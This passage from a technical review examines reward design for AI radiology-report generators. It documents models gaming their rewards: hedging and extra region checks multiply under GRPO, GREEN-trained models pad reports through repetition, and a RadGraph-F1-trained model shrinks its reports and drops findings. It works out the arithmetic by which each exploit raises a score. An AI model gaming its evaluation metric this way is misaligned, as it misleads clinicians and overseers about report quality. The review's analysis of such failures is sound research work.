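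Stage 2 used 1,909 worked examples, each with findings, reasoning and an impression. The reasoning in 1,292 of them included a total of 3,172 second looks. For each second look, a language model rewrote a sentence about the region to include at least one hedge from a list of twelve, then added a short summary that also had to contain a hedge. If the result failed an automatic check twice, a program inserted "may" or "which may". The 1,292 examples should therefore average about five hedges or more. Radiologists' reports in MIMIC-CXR average 0.56, even when hedges are counted using a longer list of 35.

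Stage 3 was GRPO, with four answers per X-ray and four rewards:

- The format reward checks that the three sections are present and in order.
- The accuracy reward measures agreement with the reference report on CheXbert's 14 labels.
- The coherence reward measures whether the reasoning fits the findings and the impression.
- The visual grounding reward measures how well the boxed region matches the text about it.

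The prompt was the same in stages 2 and 3, so it can't explain any change in behavior between them.

### Comparing a box with random boxes

The visual reward uses BiomedCLIP, a model that scores how similar an image and a text are. The score for each second look is the similarity between the text and the chosen box, minus the average similarity between the text and random boxes of the same area on the same X-ray. The reward is the average of these scores over all second looks in the answer, or zero if there are none.

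The subtraction matters because almost any piece of a chest X-ray has some similarity to a sentence about a chest X-ray. Suppose a random box scores 0.30 for "the heart appears enlarged", the whole image 0.32 and a box around the heart 0.36:

| Second looks in the answer | Average raw similarity | Average after subtraction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 |
| A random place | 0.30 | 0 |
| The whole image | 0.32 | 0 |
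| The heart | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| The heart, twice | 0.36 | 0.06 |
| The heart and a random place | 0.33 | 0.03 |

With raw similarity, any box would earn most of the available reward. After the subtraction, a random box earns zero on average, and a whole-image box always earns zero because it is the only box of that area. Matching the area also removes any advantage that large boxes have just because they contain more of the chest.

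Xu and colleagues used raw similarity in their reward, but they had less need for this subtraction. Their model draws one box for the same phrase in every answer, so generic similarity raises all the rewards in a GRPO group by about the same amount and mostly cancels out. Some of UR²-MLLM's answers contain a second look and others don't, so without the subtraction, the answers with a second look would nearly always earn higher rewards.

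An appendix caption instead describes the visual reward as agreement with the uncertain regions from stage 1. But that reward would require boxes for the stage 3 X-rays, and the developers say this stage needed no additional annotation.

### What the correction leaves open

Random boxes of the same size are easy to beat. Comparing against them corrects for size and generic similarity, but a box in the heart's usual position will still match a sentence about the heart better than most of them.

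The reward also depends on how well BiomedCLIP matches words to locations in an image. *XBench* (Luo, Shu and colleagues, 2025) tested this by checking whether the strongest point of a model's heat map for a finding fell inside the region that radiologists had marked. On the ChestX-ray14 dataset, BiomedCLIP succeeded 9.1% of the time, compared with 61.6% for the best model tested. Scoring a cropped box is a different task from producing a heat map over a whole image, so BiomedCLIP may do better as a reward, but it is still a weak basis for one. In Xu and colleagues' training run, adding similarity to an overlap reward raised the average IoU from 0.72 to 0.79, but similarity failed when it was the only signal for location. The main description of UR²-MLLM's rewards does not include an overlap reward.

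The similarity score also probably doesn't reflect whether a claim is true or how firmly the model states it. *The Effect of Negation on CLIP in Medical Imaging* (2025) found that CheXagent, a different chest X-ray model, can represent a finding and its negation almost identically because their wording is so similar. If BiomedCLIP has the same weakness, "effusion", "possible effusion" and "no effusion" would all get about the same visual reward for the same box, and a hedge would affect this reward mainly by triggering a second look.

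In *Learning to Zoom Efficiently with a Contrastive Curriculum*, Helm and Gurevych (2026) use a stricter comparison to train a model to zoom in on details in ordinary images. They compare the region the model chooses with another that overlaps it, and increase the overlap as training proceeds. The reward depends on how much more probable the model's own next passage is after the chosen region than after the alternative, and the model receives it only if its final answer is correct. In UR²-MLLM, comparing the chosen box with a nearby one would make it harder to earn credit for a roughly placed box, and requiring correctness would remove credit for second looks that support a false finding.

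Because the visual reward is averaged over looks, another look of the same quality leaves it unchanged, as the repeated heart box in the table shows. Extra looks therefore carry no direct penalty. A poor look lowers the average, but the reward doesn't depend on whether the model had any reason to be uncertain. If the model can find one region that reliably beats random boxes, an answer that looks there gets a higher reward than one that doesn't look again.

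Other developers have designed rewards to discourage unnecessary looks. *S1-VL* (2026), a model for scientific images, has a separate reward that is highest for a single use of its image tools and falls with each further use. *CodeV* (2025) keeps its tool reward close to zero for tasks that don't require a visual search, on the grounds that a reward for every tool call could encourage needless ones.

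### Twice as many second looks

The developers compared the model before and after GRPO on 3,858 test cases, of which 35.0% needed a second look. They derive uncertainty from hedging words, so "needed" probably means the radiologist had hedged, not that a second look would have changed the report. The last two rows of the table are calculated from the published figures.

| | After supervised training | After GRPO |
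|---|---|---|
| Cases with a second look | 25.5% | 51.6% |
| Cases needing one that got one (recall) | 25.6% | 64.3% |
| Cases not needing one that got one | 25.4% | 44.8% |
| Second looks that were needed (precision) | 35.1% | 43.6% |

Before GRPO, the model looked again equally often whether or not the case called for it. Afterwards, it chose cases better than chance, but it also looked again more often, in 51.6% of cases. Choosing that many cases at random would have given a recall of about 51.6%, so roughly 26 points of the 39-point rise in recall come from looking more often and 13 from choosing better.

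In the same appendix that describes the visual reward differently, second looks rise to 74.5% of cases, not 51.6%. The lower figure is more plausible. With a recall of 64.3%, a rate of 74.5% would mean a precision of only 30%, which contradicts the developers' statement that precision improved. The caption may instead give the share of cases without a second look before GRPO, which was 74.5% (100% minus 25.5%).

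### More hedging

The developers also counted hedges in 200 test reports and in each model's output for the same cases. These are the rates per thousand words:

| Text | "appears" | "suggestive of" |
|---|---|---|
| Radiologists' reports | 2.03 | 0.49 |
| Model after supervised training | 4.34 | 2.17 |
| Model after GRPO without the visual reward | 6.65 | 2.77 |
| Model after GRPO with all four rewards | 8.11 | 4.74 |

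The developers don't say whether the models' counts include their reasoning, but the published rates indicate that they almost certainly do. This matters because radiologists' reports have no reasoning section, and the stage 2 hedges were written into that section. Each rate must be a whole number of occurrences divided by the total number of words. The nine rates for the radiologists' reports all fit a total of about 12,300 words, or 61 per report. The six rates for the model without the visual reward fit no total below about 32,000 words, or 160 per case. Findings and an impression would rarely be that long by themselves.

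The gap between radiologists and models is therefore partly due to the difference between two kinds of text. The radiologists' rates also come from small counts. A rate of 0.49 per thousand in 12,300 words is only six uses of "suggestive of". The increase during GRPO is more informative because it compares outputs in the same format, though a change in the relative length of the reasoning could still account for some of it.

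"Appears" is also an ambiguous marker of doubt. Rabaey and colleagues showed experts five example sentences for "appear", and all five described something normal or unchanged, such as lungs that "appear clear". Some of UR²-MLLM's extra uses of the word may soften normal statements in the same way. The published counts don't separate these from uses that express doubt about an abnormal finding.

### Why the hedges multiplied

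The habit very likely began with the supervised examples. The instructions for writing them gave "appears enlarged" as an example phrase and required "suggestive of" in place of "suggestive". After training on these examples, the model used "appears" twice as often as radiologists and "suggestive of" more than four times as often. The developers conclude that GRPO amplified an existing overuse of generic hedges.

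That doesn't explain why GRPO strengthened it. The visual reward could explain part of the increase, since only answers with a second look can earn it and the model had learned to look again after a hedge. However, "appears" also became more common without this reward. In the table, adding the visual reward accounts for about 39% of the rise in "appears" during GRPO and 77% of the rise in "suggestive of". The reward may have affected which hedges the model used more than how many, since "could", "possibly" and "might" were all more frequent without it. Each version also seems to represent a single training run, so some of the difference could be chance.

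The accuracy reward might also have contributed. *CURV* evaluated uncertainty expressions as part of its reward. If UR²-MLLM inherited that part, hedging could have been rewarded directly, though the description of its accuracy reward mentions only the 14 labels. Hedging could still increase the score under those labels, depending on how the reward treats CheXbert's "uncertain" category. GRPO may also simply have reinforced phrases that were already common in the answers it sampled.

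So hedging grew under a mixture of four rewards, none of which tests individual sentences for entailment. This is weaker evidence than showing that a model learned to hedge false claims so that they pass a check. Removing the hedges from the outputs and seeing whether the rewards fall would test this directly, but the developers report no such test.

### Whether the reports improved

The label scores barely moved as hedges became more common. They should have risen if hedging had been inflating the accuracy reward. The table gives CheXbert scores averaged over the labels, so rare findings count as much as common ones, and ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap.

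| Training | Precision | Recall | F1 | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised only | 17.3% | 32.3% | 13.6% | 21.4 |
| GRPO without the visual reward | 26.1% | 30.6% | 13.0% | 16.1 |
| GRPO with all four rewards | 18.0% | 32.4% | 14.0% | 32.7 |

GRPO with all four rewards made the wording much closer to the references, but clinical F1 rose by less than half a point. Training without the visual reward gave lower F1 and recall, which the developers cite as evidence that the reward helps. They don't discuss precision, which was 8 points higher without it.

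UR²-MLLM still did better than the seven models the developers compared it with on MIMIC-CXR. Its F1 averaged over labels was 14.0%, against 5.2% for CURV, and its F1 with all labels pooled was 63.0%, against 57.1%. The large gap between its two F1 scores suggests it does far better on common labels than on rare ones.

It is hard to tell how much of this comes from second looks. In the developers' comparison, the model scored 27.0 on BLEU-1, another measure of word overlap, while a version without second looks scored 10.7. But five of that version's text scores match those of CURV's stage 2 model to the last digit. The developers apparently reused CURV's results instead of retraining their own model without second looks, so the gap may also reflect different training examples.

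The developers report that calibration improved in their analysis of individual findings. They also had GPT-4o rate the reasoning in 50 outputs per model from 1 to 5. GPT-4o was given the radiologist's report but not the image, and no radiologist rated the outputs. After GRPO, the score for placing hedges appropriately rose from 2.38 to 2.56, while clinical plausibility fell from 2.26 to 2.02 and faithfulness to the reference fell from 2.38 to 2.26. With so few outputs, the gain in the hedging score could be due to chance, and the evidence for a loss of plausibility is only slightly stronger.

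One of the developers' success cases shows how a second look can go wrong without affecting the score. The model writes in its reasoning that a small mass on the left "appears to be consistent with a tumor" and boxes the whole left lung. It then writes that the lung is not consistent with a tumor, and in the next sentence that this raises concern for cancer. Neither the radiologist's report nor the model's final report mentions a mass. A check of the final report would miss these errors, and the visual reward could still give credit for the box.

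*Calibrated Confidence Expression for Radiology Report Generation*, by Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues (2026), describes ConRad, a model that writes a report and then gives its confidence separately, as a score from 0 to 10. If p is that confidence on a scale from 0 to 1 and s is the report's GREEN score, the GRPO reward is proportional to s log p + (1 − s) log(1 − p), which is highest when p equals s. Training adjusts only the confidence score, so the model can't raise its reward by hedging or shortening the report. The average gap between confidence and GREEN score fell from 0.64 to 0.11, while the GREEN score stayed about the same (0.257 before and 0.252 after). When three raters judged 50 of the reports, ConRad's confidence had a correlation of 0.27 with their average ratings, up from 0.07 for the untrained model, so it is still only a rough guide to what clinicians think of a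 report.

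## A GREEN-based reward that produced longer reports

*CheXalign* (Hein, Chen and colleagues, 2024) used GREEN to choose which reports a chest X-ray model should learn to imitate, whereas ConRad's training did not change how reports were written. After the CheXalign training, one model wrote reports two and a half times as long as before, mostly by repeating itself.

### How repetition raises the score

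GREEN gives a language-model judge the draft and the reference. The judge lists the findings that match and counts the clinically significant errors, which can be of six types: a false finding, a missing finding, a wrong location, a wrong severity, a comparison with an earlier scan that the reference doesn't make, and a missing comparison. The score is:

GREEN = matched findings / (matched findings + significant errors)

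Insignificant errors don't count, and a draft with no matches scores 0.

A draft with three matches and two errors scores 3/5, or 0.60. If the draft repeats each correct finding and the judge counts six matches and two errors, the score rises to 6/8, or 0.75, although the draft contains no new information.

Repeating the whole report can also raise the score, even if the judge counts false statements twice, because repetition doesn't duplicate omissions. If the two errors are one false finding and one omission, doubling the report gives six matches and three errors, for a score of 0.67. This may be why repeating whole reports raised GREEN in the padding test described earlier.

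One extra match of this kind raises the score by (1 − GREEN)/(n + 1), where n is the number of matches and errors so far. The gain is zero for a perfect report and largest for a bad one. Restating a finding can also score higher than reporting a new one. In the example, repeating one match gives a score of 4/6, or 0.67. A new finding gives 4/5 if it fills the omission and 3/6 if it is unsupported, so it scores higher on average than the repeat only if it has more than a 56% chance of being right.

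All this depends on the judge counting a repeated finding as another match. In their prompt, Ostmeier and colleagues ask for the number of matched findings but give no rule for repeats. Their judge is a 7-billion-parameter model trained on GPT-4's assessments of 100,000 report pairs. To create the pairs, they matched reports at random or by similarity, removed and shuffled sentences, altered details and used AI-written drafts. None of these methods deliberately repeats a finding, so the training data probably included few examples of repeated findings.

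### Training on preferences

Hein and colleagues wanted to train on preferences between reports without paying radiologists to supply them. They started with two models already trained on radiologists' reports, CheXagent (8 billion parameters) and the newer CheXagent-2 (3 billion). For each training X-ray, the model wrote four reports, and GREEN scored them against the radiologist's report. The highest-scoring report was labeled "chosen" and the lowest-scoring "rejected". In separate runs, the text-similarity measure BERTScore replaced GREEN.

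GREEN is a rough substitute for a radiologist here. When Ostmeier and colleagues tested it on pairs of reports where two radiologists had the same preference, GREEN matched that preference 62% of the time, with an uncertainty range of 49% to 75%.

The basic training algorithm was Direct Preference Optimization (DPO). For each report, DPO divides the probability that the model now gives it by the probability that the starting model gave it. If this ratio is c for the chosen report and r for the rejected one, the loss is:

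−log σ(β log c − β log r)

Here σ is an S-shaped function that maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, and β controls how closely the model stays to its starting point. Training reduces the loss by making the chosen report more likely relative to the rejected one.

Hein and colleagues also tried four variants. LC-DPO corrects for length, and IPO changes the loss to reduce overfitting. KTO uses individual reports labeled good or bad instead of pairs. ORPO adds a preference term to ordinary next-word training.

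### How this differs from GRPO

In DPO as used here, all scoring happens before training starts. CheXagent generated about 320,000 reports, four for each of 80,000 X-rays, and GREEN scored each one once. Training uses only the order of the scores, so a small difference counts as much as a large one.

GRPO scores new reports throughout training and uses the size of the differences between their scores. *Enhancing Radiology Report Generation and Visual Grounding using Reinforcement Learning* (Gundersen, Deperrois and colleagues, 2025) describes a GRPO run in which the model wrote eight answers to each of 512 prompts at each of 300 steps, about 1.2 million in total. GREEN takes about one second per report on an A100 processor, so scoring that many would take roughly 360 hours of processor time, compared with 94 hours for CheXagent's pairs.

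Models trained with GRPO or DPO can both exploit a judge. Under GRPO, a draft that repeats itself immediately gets a higher reward, and the model can repeat itself more as long as the reward keeps rising. Under DPO, the model learns whatever distinguishes chosen from rejected reports, including length, and may exaggerate it well beyond any example, because the judge doesn't score what the model writes during training. Hein and colleagues cite earlier work showing that DPO amplifies small length biases in its training pairs.

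Both methods also discourage the model from moving far from its starting point. DPO does this through β, while GRPO, as *RadHiera* (2025) describes it, uses a separate penalty. Neither β nor the penalty limits length directly. Some newer methods lie between DPO and GRPO. *Rethinking the Efficiency and Effectiveness of Reinforcement Learning for Radiology Report Generation* (2026) describes one called OISA, in which the model repeatedly generates new preference data for its own training.

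### The growth in length

Hein and colleagues chose each algorithm's settings, such as β, by comparing finished models on validation data. The table gives CheXagent's average report length when they chose the settings by GREEN and when they chose them by a length-corrected version of GREEN. The last two columns give test results for the settings chosen by the length-corrected version. CheXbert F1 is an average of four versions of that score.

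| Training | Words, settings chosen by GREEN | Words, settings chosen with length correction | GREEN | CheXbert F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before preference training | 55.8 | 55.8 | 0.249 | 47.9 |
| DPO | 140.2 | 68.7 | 0.325 | 51.4 |
| LC-DPO | 111.5 | 53.5 | 0.320 | 48.1 |
| IPO | 100.2 | 58.0 | 0.326 | 49.3 |
| KTO | 71.3 | 55.9 | 0.328 | 51.7 |
| ORPO | 63.1 | 63.1 | 0.322 | 51.5 |

Radiologists' reports on the same X-rays averaged 58.4 words.

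Corbière and colleagues write that the reward made reports up to 2.5 times longer, mostly through repetition. The original figures support this, but 2.5 is the most extreme result, from one algorithm and one model. Hein and colleagues based the claim that most of the added length was repetition on their reading of the reports, not on a count of repeated sentences. They call the repetition "very likely" a form of reward hacking.

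GREEN scores determined both which training pairs were used and which finished model was selected. The 140-word and 69-word DPO models learned from the same pairs, so much of the extra length came from the choice between finished models. A developer who trains several models and keeps the one with the best score can therefore end up with one that games the metric, even if most of the others don't.

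In the training pairs, chosen reports were only slightly longer than rejected ones, by 6.9% when selected with GREEN and 5.8% with BERTScore. But longer reports tended to score higher only in the GREEN runs. For CheXagent-2, the gap was much larger, at 19.3%, but the reports grew only from 46.8 words to 60.9, close to the radiologists' average. A bias towards long reports in the training pairs is therefore not enough to predict how much longer a model's reports will become.

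### Whether the reports also improved

CheXbert F1 rose from 47.9 to over 51 with DPO, KTO and ORPO. Repeating a finding doesn't add another CheXbert label, so the rise suggests that these models reported more of the right findings and that padding doesn't explain all of the gains. The gain in GREEN was nearly the same for all five algorithms, but LC-DPO barely improved on CheXbert. Its reports were shorter than before training, so a higher GREEN score doesn't guarantee better findings even when reports don't get longer.

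The DPO model with the corrected settings still seems to have benefited from longer reports on other hospitals' data. On CheXpert Plus, its GREEN score rose by 30%, but its length-corrected score rose by only 10%. The KTO model's scores rose by 37% and 31%, respectively.

CheXagent reached a CheXbert F1 of 54.6 after KTO with BERTScore, compared with 51.7 with GREEN, even though GREEN is designed for radiology and BERTScore is not. Hein and colleagues suggest that the model had over-optimized for GREEN. For CheXagent-2, however, KTO with GREEN raised the F1 from 55.1 to 56.4, while KTO with BERTScore left it essentially unchanged at 55.0.

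Only one radiologist took part in the evaluation, marking correct and incorrect statements in 18 reports from six models on three X-rays that the researchers had selected. In one case, before training with GREEN, CheXagent-2 missed small effusions on both sides and wrongly called the rest of the lungs clear. After the training, it made neither mistake.

Some of the 18 reports repeated findings. For one X-ray, the GREEN-trained CheXagent-2 wrote ten sentences, two of which repeated earlier statements of "no pneumothorax" and "no pleural effusion". In another report, the GREEN-trained CheXagent said twice that there was no edema. These are all safe statements of normal findings. A BERTScore-trained model also repeated "no pneumothorax", so not every repetition is a response to GREEN. The radiologist's sample didn't include the model that wrote 140-word reports.

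### Attempts to control length

Hein and colleagues' length-corrected score, LC-GREEN, divides GREEN by the ratio of the draft's length to the reference's length when the draft is longer. In the earlier example, if the original report was as long as its reference, doubling its length would lower its score from 0.60 to 0.75/2, or about 0.38.

The length penalty in LC-GREEN stops wholesale copying but not the repetition of short sentences. Suppose the draft and the reference each have 58 words. Adding "there is no pneumothorax" a second time makes the draft 7% longer. If the judge counts another match, GREEN rises from 0.60 to 0.67 and LC-GREEN from 0.60 to 0.62. A draft shorter than its reference can repeat sentences without penalty until it reaches the reference's length. Hein and colleagues used LC-GREEN only to choose settings, so their results don't show whether a model trained on it would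 learn to exploit these loopholes.

LC-DPO instead changes the training loss, adding a multiple of the length difference between the chosen and rejected reports inside σ. When the chosen report is longer, the loss is already lower, so the model learns less from that pair. The LC-DPO model with the best GREEN score used a weak correction and still wrote reports twice as long as before training.

*DobicVLM* (2026) includes a length component in a GRPO reward. The component is 1 for any length between 80 and 450 and falls gradually outside that range. It makes up only 5% of the total reward, and a report could grow more than fivefold without leaving the range. Another 30% depends on how many anatomical terms from a fixed list the report contains. Each term counts once, whether or not the statement about it is correct.

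Gundersen and colleagues used RadCliQ as the reward and kept GREEN for evaluation. GREEN rose from 29.1 to 32.7 on a 100-point scale, and a general-purpose model that initially wrote long reports soon wrote shorter ones. But leaving GREEN out of the reward doesn't remove its bias. When they rewarded BERTScore or GLEU (another measure of text overlap), they warned that longer answers might explain part of the higher GREEN scores. Rewarding RadGraph-F1 made answers shorter.

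Li, Qin and colleagues (2025) repeated the GREEN and DPO approach with CT reports in *μ²Tokenizer*. GREEN rose from 0.384 to 0.429 on CT-RATE. Their main results don't include report length, so it is hard to tell how much repetition contributed to the gain. However, word overlap with the references also rose, which makes extreme padding unlikely.

The more direct solution is to give no credit for the number of matches. Error counts such as RadMatch's work this way, so repeating a correct finding can't improve them. GREEN's judge already produces such a count, and Ostmeier and colleagues found that it agreed with radiologists' total error counts better than the GREEN score did (Kendall's tau of 0.79 versus 0.63).

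However, an error count is not always the better measure of quality. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* compared GREEN's error count with its score, using GPT-4.1 mini as the judge. On chest X-ray reports in which experts had counted errors, the count had a tau of 0.56 and the score 0.33. On reports from nine types of imaging that experts had rated from 0 to 5, the count had a tau of 0.20 and the score 0.42. A plain count ignores how much a report gets right, and it can favor leaving findings out, as the comparison with empty reports showed.

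### No check against the image

GREEN compares only text, so it can't measure whether the model based a correct sentence on the relevant part of the X-ray. It is also weak at counting location errors in the text. Location was the only one of the six error types for which GREEN's counts were further from the radiologists' average than those of GPT-4 and all six individual radiologists.

Hein and colleagues also froze the image encoder during CheXalign's training and trained only the language model. Average accuracy on six other tasks, including identifying diseases and answering questions about X-rays, stayed at about 76% for CheXagent and 82% for CheXagent-2. The language model may still have learned to use the encoder's output better when writing reports, but a higher GREEN score isn't evidence that it did.

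Neither model drew boxes in its reports, so the case doesn't show how preference training would affect boxes. In principle, repetition could also raise a spatial score. In the four-sentence example, the draft has two boxed findings, one correct and one wrong, for a spatial precision of 1/2. Repeating the correct sentence with its box would raise this to 2/3, while grounding precision would stay at 1/1. Repeating "no pneumothorax" would change neither score, because that sentence has no box.

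## A RadGraph-F1 reward that produced very short reports

Rewarding GREEN made CheXagent's reports longer. But when Gundersen and colleagues trained RadVLM, another chest X-ray model, with RadGraph-F1 as the reward, its average report shrank by more than half and every other measure of quality got worse.

### How RadGraph-F1 compares two reports

RadGraph is a set of 500 chest X-ray reports in which radiologists marked the clinical terms and the relations between them. *Improving the Factual Correctness of Radiology Report Generation with Semantic Rewards* (Delbrouck, Chambon and colleagues, 2022) builds a reward from the output of a language model trained on these annotations.

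The language model first picks out entities, which are words or phrases for anatomy ("lung") or an observation ("effusion"). It labels each observation as present, uncertain or absent. It then links entities that modify, locate or suggest one another. In "small left pleural effusion", "small" modifies "effusion", "left" modifies "pleural", and "pleural" locates "effusion".

The score has three versions, which differ in what counts as a match:

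- The simple version requires the same word with the same label.
- The partial version also requires the two reports to agree on whether the word has an outgoing relation.
- The complete version also requires the same type of relation, pointing to the same word.

Each version calculates precision and recall over these items and combines them into F1. (The formula described earlier instead scores terms and relations separately and averages the two.)

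The reference in the four-sentence example has twelve entities if the language model splits it up in the usual way. These are the scores for four drafts:

| Draft | Simple | Partial | Complete |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opacity on the wrong side | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Opacity and effusion both on the wrong side | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.83 |
| "No pneumothorax, heart size normal" | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| "Effusion, opacity, normal, no pneumothorax" | 0.50 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

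The simple version gives a full score to a draft that swaps the sides of both findings, because the same words appear in both reports. The complete version deducts only 0.17 for the swap. It deducts much more for bare keywords, since "effusion" without a location no longer matches.

Repetition doesn't raise the score under any version, because each distinct item counts once. Grammar doesn't affect the score either, so "There is no evidence of pneumothorax" and "no pneumothorax" each count as one absent observation.

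### Why a short report can score well

Suppose a reference has 20 items. A full-length draft also has 20, of which 4 match, so its F1 is 8/40, or 0.20. If the model cuts the draft to its 6 safest items and 3 of them match, F1 rises to 6/26, or 0.23. Only one of the 14 deleted items was right, so removing them lowered recall less than it raised precision.

The safest items tend to come from standard normal phrases. "No pneumothorax" is especially safe under the complete version because it is a single item with no relation to get wrong. Describing an abnormality is riskier: "right lower zone opacity" contains four items, and the model can lose all four if it names the wrong side and writes "lung base" instead of "lower zone".

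F1 doesn't always favor short reports. An extra item raises F1 if its chance of matching is more than half the current F1 (the rule from the section on omissions). At an F1 of 0.20, leaving out an item therefore helps only if its chance of matching is below 10%.

### Four rewards on one model

Gundersen and colleagues made RadVLM by training Qwen3-VL-8B, a general vision-language model, on over a million image-text pairs. They then ran the GRPO training described earlier (300 steps, eight answers per prompt) with each of four rewards: RadCliQ, BERTScore, RadGraph-F1 and GLEU.

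| Reward | Characters per report | RadGraph-F1 | CheXbert F1, labels pooled | GREEN | BERTScore | RadCliQ (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (before GRPO) | 207 | 19.0 | 49.0 | 29.1 | 53.3 | 1.14 |
| RadCliQ | 171 | 25.8 | 57.0 | 32.7 | 59.2 | 0.86 |
| BERTScore | 206 | 23.9 | 56.5 | 33.1 | 61.6 | 0.93 |
| RadGraph-F1 | 93 | 20.1 | 34.1 | 23.5 | 48.8 | 1.20 |
| GLEU | 209 | 25.3 | 56.0 | 33.7 | 59.2 | 0.92 |

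A 93-character report is as long as "The lungs are clear. No pleural effusion or pneumothorax. Heart size is within normal limits." The published scores don't show whether RadVLM's short reports looked like this or like lists of keywords, but they suggest that it stopped reporting many findings. CheXbert F1 averaged over the 14 labels fell from 30.5 to 18.4, a larger relative drop than in the pooled score, so performance on rare findings probably fell most.

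Gundersen and colleagues see "strong signs of reward hacking", and the results are consistent with that, since the rewarded score, RadGraph-F1, rose while all the others fell. But it rose by only 1.1 points, less than it did under each of the other three rewards. A model that had found an efficient way to exploit RadGraph-F1 should have scored higher on it than models trained on other rewards.

One possible reason is that the run used the complete version of RadGraph-F1 as its reward, while the evaluation reports the partial version. The complete score may have risen more than the partial score in the table.

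The mismatch probably isn't the whole explanation, though. When Delbrouck and colleagues trained a model with the complete version, its partial score still rose from 20.2 to 31.6, close to the 34.7 they got by rewarding the partial version directly. Their reward also included BERTScore, which may have prevented a collapse.

RadVLM may have got stuck writing short reports. If short reports scored above their group's average early in training, GRPO would have made them more common. Soon all eight samples in a group would have been short, and GRPO can't reinforce a better long report that the model no longer writes. In that case the reward started the collapse, but the final model doesn't maximize it well. A plot of the complete score and report length over the 300 steps would help settle this.

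The GRPO formula could have contributed too. As Gundersen and colleagues write it, the formula averages over the words of each answer, so each word in a short answer has more influence on training. But reports kept their length under BERTScore and GLEU, so this can't explain the collapse by itself.

### What the other scores reveal

The run would look like a small success if RadGraph-F1 were the only measure. The damage is visible because Gundersen and colleagues also measured things they hadn't rewarded.

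An extra metric is more informative the more it differs from the reward. With RadCliQ as the reward, every reported metric improved, but BERTScore, CheXbert similarity and RadGraph-F1 are components of RadCliQ. The gains in GREEN and in ROUGE-L, which rose from 26.0 to 29.9, are more independent evidence.

The BERTScore run is a cleaner test. Its reward contains no disease labels, yet CheXbert F1 rose by 7.5 points. GREEN also rose. Its bias towards length can't explain the gain over the starting model, because reports stayed about as long as before training. Length could explain why the BERTScore and GLEU runs scored slightly higher on GREEN than the RadCliQ run, whose reports were shorter.

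### Why a composite is harder to exploit

A trick that raises one component of a composite reward still lowers the total if it lowers the other components by more. *Scaling medical imaging report generation with multimodal reinforcement learning* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses RadCliQ's weights for such a reward, with 0.370 for BERTScore, 0.253 for CheXbert similarity and 0.377 for RadGraph-F1. Under these weights, RadVLM's short reports would have gained 0.4 points from RadGraph-F1 and lost 1.7 from BERTScore, even before counting the missing disease labels. Their RadCliQ scores were also worse than those of the reports from before training.

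The protection depends on the components having different weaknesses. If all of them favored short reports, averaging them wouldn't help. RadVLM's reports did get 17% shorter under RadCliQ. Gundersen and colleagues think RadCliQ discourages unwanted statements. The other scores rose, so many of the deleted words were probably unnecessary.

A composite reward isn't strictly necessary either, since BERTScore and GLEU each worked alone. Both count every word in the draft and the reference, so a draft that omits half of the reference loses credit for that half, including the words RadGraph ignores.

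Three years before the RadVLM run, Delbrouck and colleagues warned that optimizing a RadGraph reward alone would encourage a model to discard grammar and string clinical terms together. They therefore gave RadGraph and BERTScore weights of 0.495 each and ordinary next-word training the remaining 0.01. Reinforcement learning did not shorten their model's reports; the median report went from 25% shorter than the radiologists' to 7% shorter.

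The model trained with the mixed reward instead almost stopped expressing uncertainty, and its recall for uncertain observations fell from 3.0% to zero. About 30% of the words that radiologists had marked as uncertain appeared in its reports as definitely present or absent. Uncertain observations are rare in the references, so ignoring them lowered the model's score only slightly. Here a factuality reward apparently removed hedges, whereas UR²-MLLM's training increased them.

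*Interleaving anatomical inspection and diagnostic reasoning for explainable radiology report generation* uses a reward that adds scores based on disease labels and anatomy to an averaged RadGraph score.

Liu and colleagues trained their model, UniRG-CXR, in two steps, starting with the RadCliQ-weighted reward. The second step added a reward of 1/(errors + 1), with a language-model judge counting the clinical errors, and a penalty for moving too far from the first step's model. They describe the penalty as critical to avoid over-optimizing the judge's score, but they added it as a precaution, not in response to gaming they had documented.

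Their comparisons partly support the design. The final score fell by 2.4% without the penalty, by 4.9% when they also merged the two steps, and by 11.4% with one step and a single reward. But the final score was the inverse of RadCliQ, which favors a reward built from RadCliQ's parts. In a run without the judge, the number of clinical errors fluctuated without steadily falling, so a composite reward like this can resist obvious gaming without teaching a model to make fewer errors.

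Four radiologists also checked UniRG-CXR's reports against the X-rays. They found an average of 0.29 significant false findings and 0.88 significant omissions per report, fewer of both than for GPT-5, MedGemma or MedVersa. The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the reward, because it didn't include the same model before reinforcement learning. Still, a model that had learned to raise its score by omitting findings would be unlikely to have the fewest omissions.

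### Keywords that beat sentences

*REVA-PO* (Guo, Tahir and Wang, 2026) gives an example of the keyword problem. The reference report describes clear lungs, no effusion or pneumonia, a normal heart and intact bones. One draft conveys the same findings in ordinary sentences, and the other begins "lungs lungs clear clear. pneumonia no no no".

| Draft | RadGraph-F1 | BLEU |
|---|---|---|
| Readable sentences | 0.500 | 0.167 |
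| Keyword string | 0.750 | 0.029 |

The readable draft probably scores lower mostly because it uses synonyms. It has "cardiac silhouette is unremarkable" where the reference has "heart size is normal", and RadGraph compares words. The keyword string copies the reference's vocabulary. BLEU, which looks for matching sequences of words, scores the readable draft higher.

This evidence comes from a chosen example, and when Guo and colleagues trained a model with RadGraph-F1 as the reward, the results were better than the example suggests. BLEU-4, which compares sequences of up to four words, rose from 0.118 to 0.123, a score far too high for a model that mostly writes keyword strings. Recall on disease labels rose from 0.431 to 0.440, so the model didn't start leaving out findings.

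Their training method may have kept the model from drifting towards keywords. At fixed intervals, it returns the model to the checkpoint with the best validation score, which combines several wording scores with RadGraph-F1. A model that drifted towards keywords would score worse on most of these and be reset to an earlier checkpoint. The RadVLM run had no such reset.

Guo and colleagues chose BLEU-4 as their reward because it did better than RadGraph-F1 on both wording and disease labels. Training with it brought BLEU-4 to 0.143 and raised label F1 from 0.474 to 0.506, compared with a label F1 of 0.480 under the RadGraph-F1 reward. This is surprising because BLEU-4 contains no medical knowledge. However, when they sampled four drafts per X-ray before reinforcement learning, BLEU-4 and label F1 agreed 75.6% of the time on whether a draft was above or below the group's average. For this model,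 text closer to the radiologist's wording was usually also more accurate.

### Penalizing short answers

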